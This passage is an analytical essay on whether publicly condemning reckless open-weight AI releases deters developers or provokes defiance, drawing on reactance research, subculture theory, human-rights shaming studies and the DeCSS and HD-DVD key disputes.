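# Whether condemning reckless AI releases backfires: reactance and status among developers who defy safety norms

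## How condemnation is meant to restrain developers, and how it could backfire

People have proposed condemnation as one way to restrain developers of artificial intelligence (AI). Condemning a release means publicly disapproving of it to make the act, or the person responsible, shameful. The idea appeals most where other tools are weak. A regulator can inspect a large company and a court can fine it, but much AI development happens among small firms, hobbyists and pseudonymous developers across many countries. Many of them work with open-weight models, whose numerical parameters anyone can download, run and alter. Once someone posts a dangerous model, copies spread and nobody can recall them, so punishing the developer afterwards comes too late.

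Disapproval might restrain these developers where the law does not. Developers known for recklessness may lose skilled collaborators, job offers, hosting for their models, and the respect of people whose opinion they value. If they foresee these losses, they may hold a model back. This works only if they want something that the condemners, or others who share their view, can withhold. An anonymous developer has no job to lose under his pseudonym, but he still needs somewhere to post the model and may care a great deal about his reputation among other developers under that name.

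The same pressure could make some developers more defiant, because people often resent pressure and, in some circles, disapproval from outsiders raises a person's status. Condemnation backfires if it leads to more reckless releases than silence would have.

### Stigma as a deterrent

*A moral backlash against AI will probably slow down AGI* (2023), by Geoffrey Miller, an evolutionary psychologist at the University of New Mexico, responds to a competition question about how likely it is that someone will build artificial general intelligence (AGI) by January 2043. AGI is roughly an AI that can do most of the work people do. Miller doubted that money and talent would keep growing, as he wrote that many forecasters assume when they treat technical difficulty as the main obstacle. He expected job losses, sexual uses of AI and AI-assisted violence to turn the public against the field, and he described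 how moral disgust could then deprive it of talent, funding, supplies and legal permission.

Miller argued that researchers would leave the field, because people with their skills can earn well in gaming, cybersecurity or cryptocurrency without anyone thinking them evil. Investors who already avoid tobacco and weapons would avoid AI too. Disgust spreads by association, so firms that sell chips, cloud computing, banking or legal services would withdraw to protect their reputations. Laws would also be easier to pass. Miller pointed to the bans on chemical weapons after the First World War and on human cloning after it became taboo in the 1990s. As an example of the reverse, he cited cannabis, which many American states legalised as the stigma faded.

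Miller's argument about detection applies most directly to scattered developers. He granted that bad actors will always try to evade the law, but he thought evasion would be much harder where most people regard the work as evil, because friends, relatives and colleagues would then be watching them.

Miller predicts all of this by analogy and measured none of it. The predictions also concern people with salaries, investors and landlords. A hobbyist who alters a downloaded model doesn't need investors or staff, so threats to funding and recruitment hardly affect him. The company that hosts his files could still put pressure on him, and so could his friends if they know what he is doing.

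Miller also explained why he expected AI researchers to give way. Scientists in long-condemned fields such as behaviour genetics and intelligence research have become, in his words, "self-selected for orneriness, disagreeableness, intellectual courage", whereas AI researchers are used to admiration and have few defences against its loss. This suggests that stigma would work at first but become less effective over time, as the people who mind it most leave the field. This process shrinks the field without making anybody more reckless, but further condemnation has little effect on those who remain. If any one of them can do the harm alone, the departure of the others may not help much.

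### The dispute over whether stigma works

Miller's idea drew criticism in the summer of 2025, in the comments on a forum post by Nate Soares, *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025). Soares works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that warns of human extinction from AI. His post urged people to say plainly how dangerous they think AI is, but it did not call for stigma. He wanted the content to be plain and specified that people can show this kind of courage while being polite. In a footnote he granted that apparent arrogance can annoy people and cause a backlash. As evidence, he cited responses to a forthcoming book he had written with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Of the roughly seven national-security professionals they approached, five praised it strongly. This is some evidence that blunt warnings can win over people with no stake in the matter, but it has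 little bearing on how shame affects the people who build the systems.

Miller replied with a long comment, *A plea for having the courage to morally stigmatize the people working ...* (2025), aimed at everyone who works on building AGI. He wanted critics to denounce individuals as well as risks, to ostracise them, and later to offer them a way back through whistle-blowing. He argued mainly that ordinary people expect parents to denounce anyone who threatens their children, and will not believe warnings of extinction from critics who stay on friendly terms with those they hold responsible. One commenter accepted harsh words about the work and about a company's goals but objected to calling a person evil, arguing that the label makes it harder for that person to change gradually. Miller accepted that he was polarising the matter, but answered that a decade of friendly conversation with AI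 companies had not slowed them down.

Boaz Barak, who works at OpenAI on alignment (the effort to make AI systems act as people intend), replied as one of the people Miller hoped to shame. He doubted that the tactic would work, and added that the thread, in which commenters had discussed the Nazi official Adolf Eichmann, did not make him want to talk to people with such views. This is one man's reaction, and he did not say that it made him more eager to do the work.

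A commenter whom Miller addresses as Knight made the objection that matters most for dispersed developers: "Moral stigmatizing only works against a captive audience." People who can easily ignore their critics will do so. Knight added that hostility drives away a small movement's own supporters. Calling someone evil forces bystanders into what Knight called a "moral-duel", in which they must decide whether the accused or the accuser is in the wrong. A movement with 90 per cent of the public behind it can withstand the duel, but one with 1 per cent, such as militant vegans in most countries, loses credibility that it needed for growth.

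Miller replied that the campaigns against slavery, landmines and chemical weapons all relied on stigma, and that polls suggest most people already worry about AI. He thinks these people only need to learn that they are the majority. Knight partly conceded, citing a survey in which 55 per cent of Americans agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority and 12 per cent disagreed. Another commenter said the vegan comparison is poor because nearly everybody eats meat, so condemning meat-eaters means condemning the public, whereas few people build advanced AI. Knight accepted this too, and added that campaigns against dangerous technologies have targeted companies, executives and politicians but mostly not researchers, so nobody really knows how stigma affects researchers.

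Both sides were arguing from analogy, and they were often talking about different people. Knight's moral duel is about bystanders, who may come to dislike the critics. The harder question for restraining scattered developers is how the accused will respond. In the thread, Knight guesses that they will take no notice, and Barak says he would rather not talk.

### Telling backfire from failure

Condemnation backfires when it causes more reckless releases than there would have been without it. People who argue about shaming tend to confuse this with condemnation that has no effect. Suppose twenty developers would release reckless models next year if nobody condemned them. If twenty still do after a campaign of condemnation, the campaign was ineffective. If twenty-five do because the campaign provoked five more, it backfired. A campaign that backfires is worse than silence, while an ineffective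 one wastes little beyond its organizers' time and may be worth trying again in a better form.

Judging whether condemnation backfired requires comparing the number of releases with the number there would have been without it, which nobody observes. Suppose that releases rise from twenty to thirty in the year after a campaign, but cheaper computing and better tools would have brought the number to forty anyway. In that case, the campaign prevented ten releases. AI development has grown quickly for reasons unrelated to condemnation, so a rise in releases after a campaign is weak evidence that it backfired.

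Psychologists use a narrower term, the boomerang effect, for a change in attitude or behaviour opposite to the one a message urged. Condemnation can have this effect on one person even as the total number of reckless releases falls. The effect can also be limited to attitudes. For example, someone may approve of recklessness more after a lecture against it but still release nothing.

### Four routes to backfire

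The psychologist Jack Brehm proposed the theory of **reactance** in 1966. *A 50-year review of psychological reactance theory* (2018) describes reactance as a motivational state that drives people to restore a freedom of behaviour that has been threatened or removed. People must therefore have regarded the act as their own choice and feel that someone is taking that choice away. Reactance should affect a developer who believes that anyone may publish any code, but not one who never thought of releasing a model. Because it requires no audience, it should appear as much in private and under throwaway names as in public. It should also be stronger when critics demand or forbid something than when they only describe a danger. Experiments are needed to establish how strong it is in practice.

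**Subcultural status** is esteem that a group confers by its own standards, which may reward what outsiders condemn. Grinnell College's *What is a Subculture?* recounts how the Chicago School, an early group of sociologists, traced deviance to social surroundings rather than to flaws of character. In *Delinquent Boys* (1955), Albert Cohen tried to explain why working-class gang boys stole things they did not want and broke things for fun. In his account, schools measure every boy by middle-class standards of ambition, politeness and self-control. Boys who do badly by those standards can gain status together by adopting standards that reverse the school's. The gang then considers an act right because respectable people think it wrong, so a headmaster's denunciation raises a boy's standing.

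Gresham Sykes and David Matza argued in 1957 that the reversal does not go so deep. They objected that delinquents often feel guilty and often admire honest people, which would be odd if they had really reversed conventional morality. They thought that delinquents keep most conventional values and find excuses for breaking them, one of which is to attack the motives of whoever condemns them. If defiant AI developers resemble Cohen's boys, condemnation encourages their defiance, but if they resemble the delinquents Sykes and Matza described, it still has some influence on them and they have to keep finding reasons to dismiss it.

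In *Outsiders* (1963), a founding text of labelling theory, Howard Becker argued that an act is deviant because others have succeeded in labelling it so, not because of anything in the act itself. Once people see a man chiefly as an addict or a thief, he loses access to ordinary jobs and company and drifts towards others in the same position, who teach him how to carry on and why he need not be ashamed. This complicates the deterrence argument, because the loss of colleagues and jobs that is meant to deter a developer would, on Becker's account, push him into worse company once it happened. An engineer whom no mainstream laboratory will hire might end up among the makers of uncensored models, which are open-weight models altered so that they no longer refuse requests.

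Sarah Thornton's work on British dance clubs and raves brings the theory closer to people whose status depends on skill and taste. In *Club Cultures* (1995), she adapted an idea from the French sociologist Pierre Bourdieu and called it subcultural capital. ReviseSociology's *Sarah Thornton* (2023) defines this as the tastes, styles and local knowledge that a scene values, such as a good record collection or the right slang, and adds that people can turn it into money. In a passage that Jahsonic reproduces, Thornton writes that it confers status "in the eyes of the relevant beholder". According to the publisher's synopsis at Blackwell's, mass media such as tabloid front pages sometimes helped turn a scene into a "movement".

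A developer who releases a forbidden model may gain followers, and later customers, in much the same way, but only if the relevant audience admires the release. If developers are seeking status, we would expect them to defy norms publicly under a stable name, display the condemnation they receive, and stop when their peers are unimpressed. The critic's identity also matters, since a rebuke from a despised outsider may raise a developer's status where the same rebuke from a respected programmer would lower it.

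**Publicity** can draw people to a model without any defiance on their part, because they learn from the fuss that it exists. This is commonly called the Streisand effect, after the singer Barbra Streisand, who sued in 2003 over an aerial photograph that showed her house. Hardly anyone had looked at the photograph before news of the lawsuit led hundreds of thousands of people to view it. If publicity is the cause, the extra interest should come from people who had never heard of the model and hold no grudge against its critics. It should depend more on how many people the coverage reaches than on how harsh it is, so a friendly article in the same newspaper would have drawn about as much interest. A model that everyone in the field already knows should gain little.

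**Counter-mobilisation** is organised, often funded, opposition to a norm. An early case is "Why AI Will Save the World", which the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen published while readers were still discussing Miller's 2023 essay. A commenter whom Miller addresses as havequick described it in the thread under that essay. According to havequick, Andreessen dismissed fears about AI as a moral panic and called rapid acceleration a moral obligation. Havequick thought he was trying to destroy his opponents' credibility and their ability to act together. Counter-mobilisation requires people with enough at stake to pay for it. It would probably take the form of essays, lobbying and campaign money, and target the norm or a proposed law more than any one quarrel. It can increase the number of reckless releases even if no developer feels personally threatened, because it keeps the practice legal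 and respectable. However, investors would resist costly rules in any case, so it is unclear how much of the opposition condemnation provoked.

A single scandal can trigger all four, and more ordinary explanations also need to be ruled out. Some developers release risky models because it is profitable, and some users want a model without refusals because refusals get in their way. Both groups would behave the same way without any condemnation.

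### Why the most defiant developer matters most

Suppose five developers are each able to release a dangerous model, and each has a 10 per cent chance of doing so, independently of the others. The chance that none does is 0.9⁵, or about 59 per cent, so the chance of at least one release is about 41 per cent.

A campaign of condemnation now halves the chance of release for four of the developers, to 5 per cent each. The fifth resents it, or finds that being condemned impresses his friends, and his chance rises to 30 per cent. The chance that nobody releases is then 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.7, or 0.57, so the chance of at least one release has risen slightly, from 41 to 43 per cent, even though the campaign restrained four of the five. It would have stayed the same if the fifth developer's chance had risen only to about 27.5 per cent.

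The expected number of releases has not changed. It was five times 0.1, or 0.5, and it is now four times 0.05 plus 0.3, which is also 0.5. If each release did a separate and equal amount of harm, the campaign would not have changed the expected harm. It does damage in the example because anyone can copy the model after the first release, so a second adds little. Where that holds, restraint by four developers cannot make up for a release by the fifth. Raising the defiant developer's chance of release by another percentage point now adds about 0.81 points to the chance of at least one release, against 0.60 for any of the others. A commenter under Miller's essay, whom Miller addresses as Remmelt, raised a related problem, the unilateralist's curse. When several groups can each take a risky step alone, the group that thinks the risk is lowest takes it, whatever the others believe.

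By the same arithmetic, the fifth developer's chance has to rise almost threefold before the campaign does net harm, and the required increase grows with the number of restrained developers. With twenty developers at 2 per cent each, and nineteen of them cut to 1 per cent, the last would have to go from 2 per cent to about 19. The required increase is smaller if condemnation only weakly restrains the others. If it had moved the four from 10 per cent to 8, a rise to about 17.6 per cent in the fifth would have cancelled the gain.

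The effect also depends on how likely the defiant developer was to release the model before he was condemned. In the example, he starts with the same 10 per cent chance as everyone else, but the person most likely to relish condemnation may well have meant to release the model anyway. If his chance was already 95 per cent, condemnation can hardly raise it, and halving the other four developers' chances hardly lowers the overall chance of a release. The campaign then fails without backfiring. It can backfire badly only if it provokes an undecided developer who would otherwise have held back.

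## What experiments show about pressure, shame and defiance

The closest evidence on whether condemnation could triple a developer's chance of releasing a dangerous model comes from studies of other people and of governments. Psychologists have spent sixty years testing how people respond to pressure, mostly with messages about drinking, smoking or diet. Political scientists have studied how governments respond when others denounce their human rights abuses. The psychologists can isolate causes, but their participants usually answer questionnaires alone, without an audience. Governments do have an audience, but researchers can't randomly assign which ones are shamed, so the effect of shaming is harder to isolate.

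### From threat to defiance

Jack Brehm's theory of reactance concerns particular freedoms more than a general love of liberty. Rosenberg, Coulson and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Tread on Me*, divide the process into four steps. A person believes he is free to do something, which requires knowing of the option and feeling able to take it. Something then threatens or removes that freedom. This arouses reactance, and he tries to restore the freedom.

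People react more strongly when the threatened freedom matters more to them and when the threat is more severe. Brehm thought a freedom matters more when nothing else meets the same need, so taking a dish away from a hungry man should anger him more if there is no other food in the house. He also expected a stronger reaction when the threat covers a larger share of someone's freedoms, though the few tests of this have had mixed results. Threats range from outright bans to mild attempts at persuasion, and people resist more when they think someone is set on changing their minds. By this reasoning, a demand that nobody publish model weights should provoke an open-weight developer more than an objection to one model, because the objection leaves him plenty of other models to publish.

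The most direct way to restore a freedom is to do the forbidden thing. Rosenberg and colleagues cite a 1989 study in which underage American students drank more after the drinking age rose from 18 to 21. Student drinking changes for many reasons, so a comparison over time can't establish that reactance caused the increase. People can also restore a freedom vicariously, by watching or encouraging someone else who exercises it, and they can vent their anger by disparaging whoever threatened the freedom. The forbidden option also often becomes more attractive to them.

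Vicarious restoration could matter a good deal for open-weight models. A programmer who would never release a dangerous model himself can still download one, praise it or send its maker money. People also become reactant when they see someone else lose a freedom, although their bodies respond more slowly than when they are the target. Condemning one developer might therefore provoke reactance in hundreds of onlookers, most of whom will only voice support.

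According to the theory, people who try and fail to restore a freedom may also come to accept its loss. People tend to be more motivated to restore a freedom when doing so looks moderately difficult than when it looks impossible. Developers are unlikely to accept the loss while any website will still host their files.

### Measuring the reaction

Brehm doubted that anyone could measure reactance directly, so early experimenters inferred it from its supposed results, such as a forbidden object becoming more desirable. This made it hard to test whether reactance caused those results. In 2005 Dillard and Shen proposed the measure that many researchers now use, which treats reactance as a mixture of anger and negative thoughts. Participants rate how angry, irritated, annoyed and aggravated a message made them. Either coders rate the thoughts participants write down, or participants rate their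 own. Separate questions cover the step before reactance, for example whether the message threatened the reader's freedom to choose. In *Pushing Reactance Theory* (2025), Zhou, Li and Dillard gave advice to 955 people online and found that the theory's two-step process fitted the results better than its logical alternatives.

This measure can overstate reactance, because poor arguments and personal insults also produce anger and critical thoughts, even when no freedom is threatened. An engineer annoyed by a sloppy attack on his work may score as reactant when he merely thinks his critic is wrong. *Salzburger State Reactance Scale (SSR Scale)* (Sittenthaler, Traut-Mattausch and colleagues, 2015) comes closer to what people fear from shaming, because it covers aggressive intentions as well as feelings and negative attitudes. Sittenthaler has also compared people's heart rates under legitimate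 and illegitimate restrictions, which avoids relying on self-reports.

### How much difference harsh wording makes

*Message effects on psychological reactance* (2025) pooled 33 studies from 2005 to 2024. Experiments of this kind typically give some participants a forceful message, using words such as "must", and others a gentler one, using words such as "perhaps". Forceful wording had a correlation of 0.20 with reactance, where 0 would mean no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The correlation was 0.21 for anger alone and 0.17 for negative thoughts. Whether advice was presented as a gain or a loss made almost no difference (−0.02), which shows that not every change of wording has this effect.

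In the same meta-analysis, people who had more anger or negative thoughts, the two parts of reactance, tended to be less persuaded. The correlation with persuasion was −0.23 for anger and −0.18 for negative thoughts.

If harsh wording reduces persuasion only by provoking reactance, multiplying the link from wording to reactance by the link from reactance to persuasion gives a rough size for the whole effect. Through anger it is 0.21 × −0.23, or about −0.048. Through negative thoughts it is 0.17 × −0.18, or about −0.031. Adding the two would count much of the same reaction twice, since anger and negative thoughts tend to occur together. Even the larger effect is tiny, since wording would explain only about a quarter of one per cent of the variation in how persuaded people are. With groups of equal size, readers of the harsh version would be about a tenth of a standard deviation less persuaded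 than readers of the gentle one (a standard deviation measures how widely people typically differ).

The real effect could be smaller or larger than this product. People who disagree with a message from the start are easier to annoy, so part of the link between anger and rejection probably reflects earlier disagreement. Forceful wording may also have benefits, such as clarity, that offset the irritation. Rode (2022) raised this problem about research on messages telling the public that climate scientists agree. Researchers had found in 2019 that these messages lowered support for climate policy through reactance, but the total effect on support was still unknown, because a message can annoy people and still persuade them.

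Ma, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Words that trigger*, analysed 35 studies of reactance to health messages, with 10,658 participants in total. The results broadly fitted reactance theory but varied widely between studies. Petrova (2026) reports in *Forceful language makes people resist health advice*, a news article on the analysis, that reactance was consistently but weakly associated with less persuasion. Adding more threatening features to a message did not predict a stronger reaction.

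Petrova writes that telling people what they must do "can backfire", but the usual experiment compares a harsh message with a gentle one, so it can't show whether condemnation works worse than silence. The harsh message may persuade less than the gentle one and still persuade more than saying nothing. A 1991 experiment by Bensley and Wu, which Rosenberg and colleagues present as a boomerang effect, has the same problem. College students drank more after forceful warnings about alcohol than after mild ones. This is stronger evidence than a questionnaire because it concerns what people drank, but it doesn't show how much the students would have drunk with no warning.

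### An average can hide a defiant few

A small average effect, about a tenth of a standard deviation, could mean that harsh wording slightly annoys everyone, or that nine readers in ten ignore the tone while the tenth becomes almost a full standard deviation harder to persuade. The second possibility is much more dangerous when the readers are developers who can each do the harm alone.

Several findings suggest that some people react more strongly than others. Psychologists measure how readily a person feels reactance with questionnaires such as the Hong scale, which includes the item "I find contradicting others stimulating." *Strategies and motives for resistance to persuasion* describes high scorers as independent, confrontational and inclined to resist authority, and reports that the young show more reactance than the old. In a 2024 study by Soveri and others, only participants who scored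 highly on this trait reported more reactance when a message described COVID-19 vaccination as mandatory rather than voluntary. Critics doubt that the scales measure a stable trait, and some think they mainly capture mood or emotion. Still, a fair number of hobbyist programmers would fit the description of young, independent people who dislike authority.

Political loyalties also affect how people react. *When Visual Communication Backfires* (2025) describes two experiments, with 240 and 259 participants, on images in environmental appeals. Conservatives felt more threatened than liberals by every version, but they were no more sensitive to changes in the images. If developers who distrust regulation respond similarly to safety warnings, critics will gain little with them by softening the presentation.

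### Forbidden fruit

Warning labels offer a test closer to a released model, because they are attached to something people can choose whether to use. In 1996, the psychologist Brad Bushman and Angela Stack used violent television to test whether a warning makes people want a product more (the forbidden-fruit theory) or puts them off (the tainted-fruit theory). Later work suggests that the answer depends on age. According to Gosselt (2012), an overview by Bushman and Cantor found that restrictive age ratings and content warnings attracted children and adolescents between 8 and 17, whereas ratings that were too high for them could put off children under 8.

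*Gender differences in pre-adolescent reactance to age-categorized television advisory labels* reports a survey of 203 American pupils aged roughly nine to eleven. Boys were more likely than girls to prefer programmes with ratings too old for them, and girls were more likely to prefer programmes meant for their age. Averaging the boys' and girls' answers together would have hidden both preferences. However, the pupils could barely tell the rating codes apart, so the boys may simply have liked the kind of programme that gets a high rating.

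In a better-controlled test, De Cock and Van Looy had participants choose between video game covers, some of which carried an 18+ label or a warning about violent or extreme content. The labels made the covers more desirable to both minors aged 12 to 17 and adults. Reactance theory doesn't easily explain the adults' response, because an 18+ label doesn't restrict adults. De Cock and Van Looy concluded that the role of reactance in the forbidden-fruit effect needs rethinking. The labels may have worked as advertisements by showing people who enjoy violent games which ones were violent.

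A public warning that a model will answer anything could attract users in the same way. But participants gave up nothing by choosing a picture of a game in a laboratory. The experiments are also about consumers, so they are better evidence about who would download a condemned model than about who would build one.

### A chatbot that disapproves

Cox, Wester and van Berkel (2026) tested disapproval that, unlike a label, was aimed at a particular person. In *Polite But Boring?*, 158 American adults each imagined being someone about to break a resolution, such as a patient with high blood pressure who wants fast food, or a traveller who plans to fly after deciding to cut emissions. A chatbot then tried to talk them out of it in one of three styles. The direct version told them what they should not do. The polite version suggested an alternative. The third, called verbal leakage, let its disapproval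 slip as if by accident and then corrected itself.

Participants rated the exchange on scales from 1 to 7.

| Average rating | Direct | Polite | Verbal leakage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | 2.45 | 1.73 | 2.39 |
| Threat to freedom | 2.75 | 2.00 | 2.83 |
| Persuasiveness | 2.62 | 3.44 | 3.00 |

Directness clearly provoked a worse reaction, but average anger ratings were below the scale's midpoint of 4 even among the people the chatbot lectured, meaning that on average they disagreed that it had made them angry. The third style is more relevant to condemning reckless developers. It ended with a suggestion instead of an order, yet people felt about as threatened as they did by the direct version. They may have been reacting to the disapproval they had glimpsed, or they may have felt manipulated, which the questions about threat also covered. If disapproval was the cause, critics who avoid giving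 orders but show contempt should expect much the same resentment as critics who issue demands.

The experiment had no condition in which the chatbot said nothing, so it can't show whether the chatbot's responses backfired. Nobody shamed the participants in public, no friends were watching, and the researchers measured opinions rather than later behavior. Participants had bad intentions only because the instructions told them to. A developer who has worked on a model for months has far more invested in the freedom to release it.

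### Shame from outside the group

These experiments leave out the audience, whose reactions research on groups can help explain. In a series of experiments, the social psychologist Henri Tajfel sorted people at random into groups that had no history and no task. They still gave more to members of their own group, even when this left the group with less in total. The political scientist Jack Snyder (2019), in *Backlash against human rights shaming*, uses this research to explain why shaming by outsiders tends to backfire. People draw part of their self-esteem from their group's standing, so they take an outsider's contempt as an attack on all of them. Leaders can then recruit supporters by defending the group's honour. Snyder grants that Tajfel's volunteers had been taught group loyalty all their lives, so the experiments can't prove that they acted from a need for esteem.

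Snyder's argument is only about criticism that denounces people in a way that strikes at their identity. He judged that six to eight of ten recent Human Rights Watch reports shamed a government in this sense. In all ten, the abuse reflected attitudes common in the population, so a report aimed at a minister could offend millions of people who shared his views. Similarly, critics may mean to denounce one careless release of an open-weight model, but programmers who believe in sharing code may hear an attack on what they all do.

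In her doctoral dissertation, *Backlash*, the political scientist Rochelle Terman defines defiance as an increase in the offending conduct caused by a proud reaction against the critic. She expects it when the critic has weak ties to the target or lacks credibility, and when the criticism denigrates the actor instead of the behaviour. She tested the role of ties with records from the Universal Periodic Review, in which UN members comment on one another's human rights practices. Whether governments accepted or defied criticism depended on their relationship with the critic, whichever norm was at issue.

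Terman explained the pattern in an interview with UChicago News. A government that ignores an ally's complaint puts a valuable relationship at risk. The ally also takes a risk by speaking up, which makes its complaint more believable. A rival has nothing to lose and an obvious motive to do damage, so its complaints are easy to dismiss.

However, the effect of the critic's identity is hard to separate from the effect of tone. Terman says that allies take care not to cause offence while rivals choose inflammatory language, so some of the allies' advantage may come from being more polite. Governments may also accept a recommendation at the United Nations and then do nothing about it.

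In an essay for Public Seminar, Terman describes a case in which shaming seems to have done harm. Western governments denounced an anti-homosexuality bill introduced in Uganda in 2009, some versions of which included the death penalty, and donors suspended aid. Many Ugandans came to see the bill as a test of national independence. Politicians competed to support it and the legislature passed it unanimously, although according to Terman, President Museveni would have preferred a milder bill. The law was later invalidated on a technicality. The bill had backers before any foreigner objected to it, and nobody can know how it would have fared without the condemnation. But Western pressure gave its supporters a patriotic argument they could not otherwise have made.

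Terman's explanation depends more on status than on anger. She imagines a Trump supporter who is thrown out of a restaurant for wearing a campaign hat and then boasts about it to his friends. He gains standing from the insult whether or not he cares about the rule he broke. She argues that some regimes likewise provoke foreign criticism deliberately because they can use it at home. A developer with a large following could do the same by advertising a model as the one safety campaigners don't want people to have.

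Shaming sometimes works. Snyder gives the example of foot-binding in China, where nationalists told their compatriots that the custom made the whole country look backward. These critics belonged to the group and wanted it to be respected. He also cites studies in which shaming succeeded best where local opposition to a repressive government was already strong, but he describes the overall evidence on shaming's effects as mixed. Shame also affects some members of a group much more than others. Snyder cites Galia Press-Barnathan's argument that boycotts of Israel hurt cosmopolitan Israelis, while committed nationalists ignore them. Condemning AI developers could likewise restrain those who were already careful and have no effect on the most defiant.

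### What the critics gain

Between 2008 and 2020, France criticised other countries an average of 190 times a year in the Universal Periodic Review. Even if shaming fails as often as Snyder and Terman believe, governments may keep doing it because it wins them support at home. Bassan-Nygate (2025) tested this explanation in *How Does Shaming Human Rights Violators Abroad Shape Attitudes at Home?* She gave Americans a hypothetical story about a foreign government that abused human rights, and told some of them that the United States had criticised it. Those who heard about the criticism approved more of their own government and thought it more committed to human rights, but they were also slightly more willing to tolerate some abuses at home. In a second experiment, Americans rewarded the criticism even when it was aimed at an ally, and in both experiments they did so although nothing had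 improved in the foreign country.

Persistent condemnation is therefore poor evidence that condemnation works. Terman notes that governments risk least by denouncing rivals, which are also the least likely to listen, so most shaming happens where it is least likely to work. Critics of reckless AI releases may face the same incentives. An academic who attacks a pseudonymous developer risks little and pleases colleagues who already agree, but criticising a friend's release could end the friendship. Bassan-Nygate's experiments are about governments and voters, and they don't show that anyone condemns AI developers to win approval. But even a sincere critic can fail to notice that only his own side approves.

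### From drinkers and governments to developers

In the earlier example of five developers, the average effect of harsh wording would raise a developer's chance of release from 10 per cent to about 12, well short of the 27.5 per cent at which the campaign did as much harm as good. This assumes that a developer releases a model when his willingness passes a threshold, and that willingness follows a normal distribution. A 10 per cent chance of release then places him about 1.28 standard deviations below the threshold. To reach 27.5 per cent, he would have to move about 0.68 standard deviations, roughly seven times the average effect.

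The result changes if he belongs to a defiant tenth of the population whose reaction the average hides. A shift of almost one standard deviation would raise the chance that he goes ahead with the release to about 37 per cent, more than enough for the campaign to backfire. The meta-analyses can't show which case is closer to the truth. The calculation also assumes that harsh and gentle messages differ in effect as much as condemnation and silence do, but hardly any of these experiments compared condemnation with silence.

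Health messages also differ from condemnation of developers in whom they aim to protect and how often the behaviour occurs. Most urge people to protect themselves, so a smoker can reply that his lungs are his own business. A developer whose model might help someone hurt strangers has a weaker claim to be left alone, though many developers would say that publishing code is a basic freedom. Ma and colleagues left out studies of behaviour that benefits others, such as organ donation, so we can't tell from their 10,658 participants whether this difference matters. *Message effects on psychological reactance* found that the effect of forceful language varied with how repetitive the behaviour was, and releasing a contentious model, which a developer may do only once, is less repetitive than eating or drinking.

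The experiments could also mislead in the other direction, because exposure in them is so short. A typical participant reads one message, while a notorious developer may face months of hostile posts and articles. Rosenberg and colleagues describe a "reactive spiral", in which a first threat leaves a person angry and oversensitive to the next. If this happens outside the laboratory, an experiment in which people read one health leaflet would greatly understate what a long campaign does to its target. Repeated condemnation could also provoke less anger over time, because people sometimes vent their anger on one message and then take the next more calmly.

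The comparison with governments fits some developers better than others. A president cannot choose another public, and the voters who reward his defiance also decide whether he keeps his job, but a developer can seek out forums where people admire what he does. He may still have something like allies, such as collaborators or the maintainers of software he relies on. If Terman is right, their criticism should restrain him more than a louder protest from strangers.

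Unlike a government, a developer can also abandon his name. Terman's account applies poorly to a developer who does, because he gives up the esteem his defiance earned.

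## Hackers: banned decryption codes and attacks for hire

Programmers resemble AI developers more closely than drinkers or governments do, since they publish code, often under pseudonyms, for an audience that can judge it. When film studios tried to suppress codes that unlock discs, copies multiplied and other programmers admired the people who made them. But when police pursued services that sell attacks on websites, attacks fell, though usually only for weeks. Both cases involved more legal than moral pressure, so they are better evidence about prohibition than about shame.

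### DeCSS

In October 1999 Jon Johansen, a Norwegian teenager, posted a short program called DeCSS to a mailing list. It decrypted DVDs. According to Reason's *code is speech* (2013), he had written it with two anonymous developers. Its supporters argued that anyone who has bought a DVD should be able to read its contents and copy it for personal use.

The hacker magazine *2600* put the program on its website, and the studios sued under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, a 1998 American law against tools for bypassing copy protection. Judge Lewis Kaplan of the federal court in Manhattan ruled for the studios in 2000, and an appeals court upheld his decision in 2001. *2600* took the program down, but supporters had posted copies on their own sites, some in open defiance of court orders, and the magazine linked to these until Kaplan banned that too. The code also reappeared on T-shirts,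 in haiku and in a film where it scrolled up the screen like the opening of *Star Wars*, according to *In Web Uproar, DVD Antipiracy Code Spreads Wildly* (2007), a New York Times report reprinted in The Tech, a student newspaper.

The programmer Seth Schoen wrote the haiku, which sets out every mathematical step of the unlocking in verses of five, seven and five syllables. The computer scientist David Touretzky ran an online gallery of the program in unusual forms. As Schoen recounts, Touretzky was troubled by Kaplan's view that a court could ban code that a computer can run, and asked how the law should treat a description of the same procedure in words. A poem that contains the whole procedure makes the two hard to separate, so Schoen was making a legal argument as well as showing off. In a passage quoted in flyingpenguin's *Algorithms, DVD CSS and Haiku*, Schoen describes a tradition among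 programmers of writing technical haiku "just for the fun or the challenge of writing within the constraint".

In *Coding Freedom*, the anthropologist Gabriella Coleman studied the developers of free software, who publish their code under licences that let anyone read, change and share it. Her chapter on these disputes is called "Code Is Speech". That idea came from an earlier case, in which Daniel Bernstein challenged American export controls on encryption by arguing that the First Amendment protects source code. In an interview with Communications of the ACM, Coleman says his case was crucial in spreading the idea. Bernstein did not oppose copyright and claimed it in his own software. Programmers therefore already had the principle when the studios gave them a reason to use it against copyright law.

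The principle also matched their experience of writing code. A review of Coleman's book on Jotwell, a site where legal scholars review one another's work, explains that hackers were used to expressing themselves through elegant algorithms and comments in source code. They also dealt with legal questions in their work, since *If Code Is Law, Then Coders Are Lawyers* (The Laboratorium, 2012) points out that writing free software means choosing a carefully drafted copyright licence. When a judge treated a program as a burglar's tool, he contradicted a principle they believed they understood better than he did.

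On this account, anyone who republished DeCSS was defending the craft at some legal risk, and anyone who did it cleverly was also showing the quality hackers most admire. This is closer to Thornton's subcultural capital than to Cohen's delinquent boys, who valued things because respectable people condemned them. Hackers valued wit and open code before any studio objected, and the ban gave them a new way to show both. However, Coleman studied people strongly committed to free software, who were the most likely to react this way. Her work explains what the copies meant to those who made them, but it can't show how far DeCSS would have spread if nobody had sued.

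### The key that Digg deleted

The timing is much clearer in a similar dispute from 2007. That February, a hacker found a key that unlocked the high-definition discs then on sale, a string of 32 digits and letters, and posted it on a web forum. It spread through technology blogs and, according to Dark Reading's *Effort to take down hack postings results in crippling rebellion*, users passed it round sites such as Digg and Slashdot. In April the trade group that controlled the encryption changed the keys for future discs and began sending legal letters to websites that carried the old one, but hardly anyone noticed.

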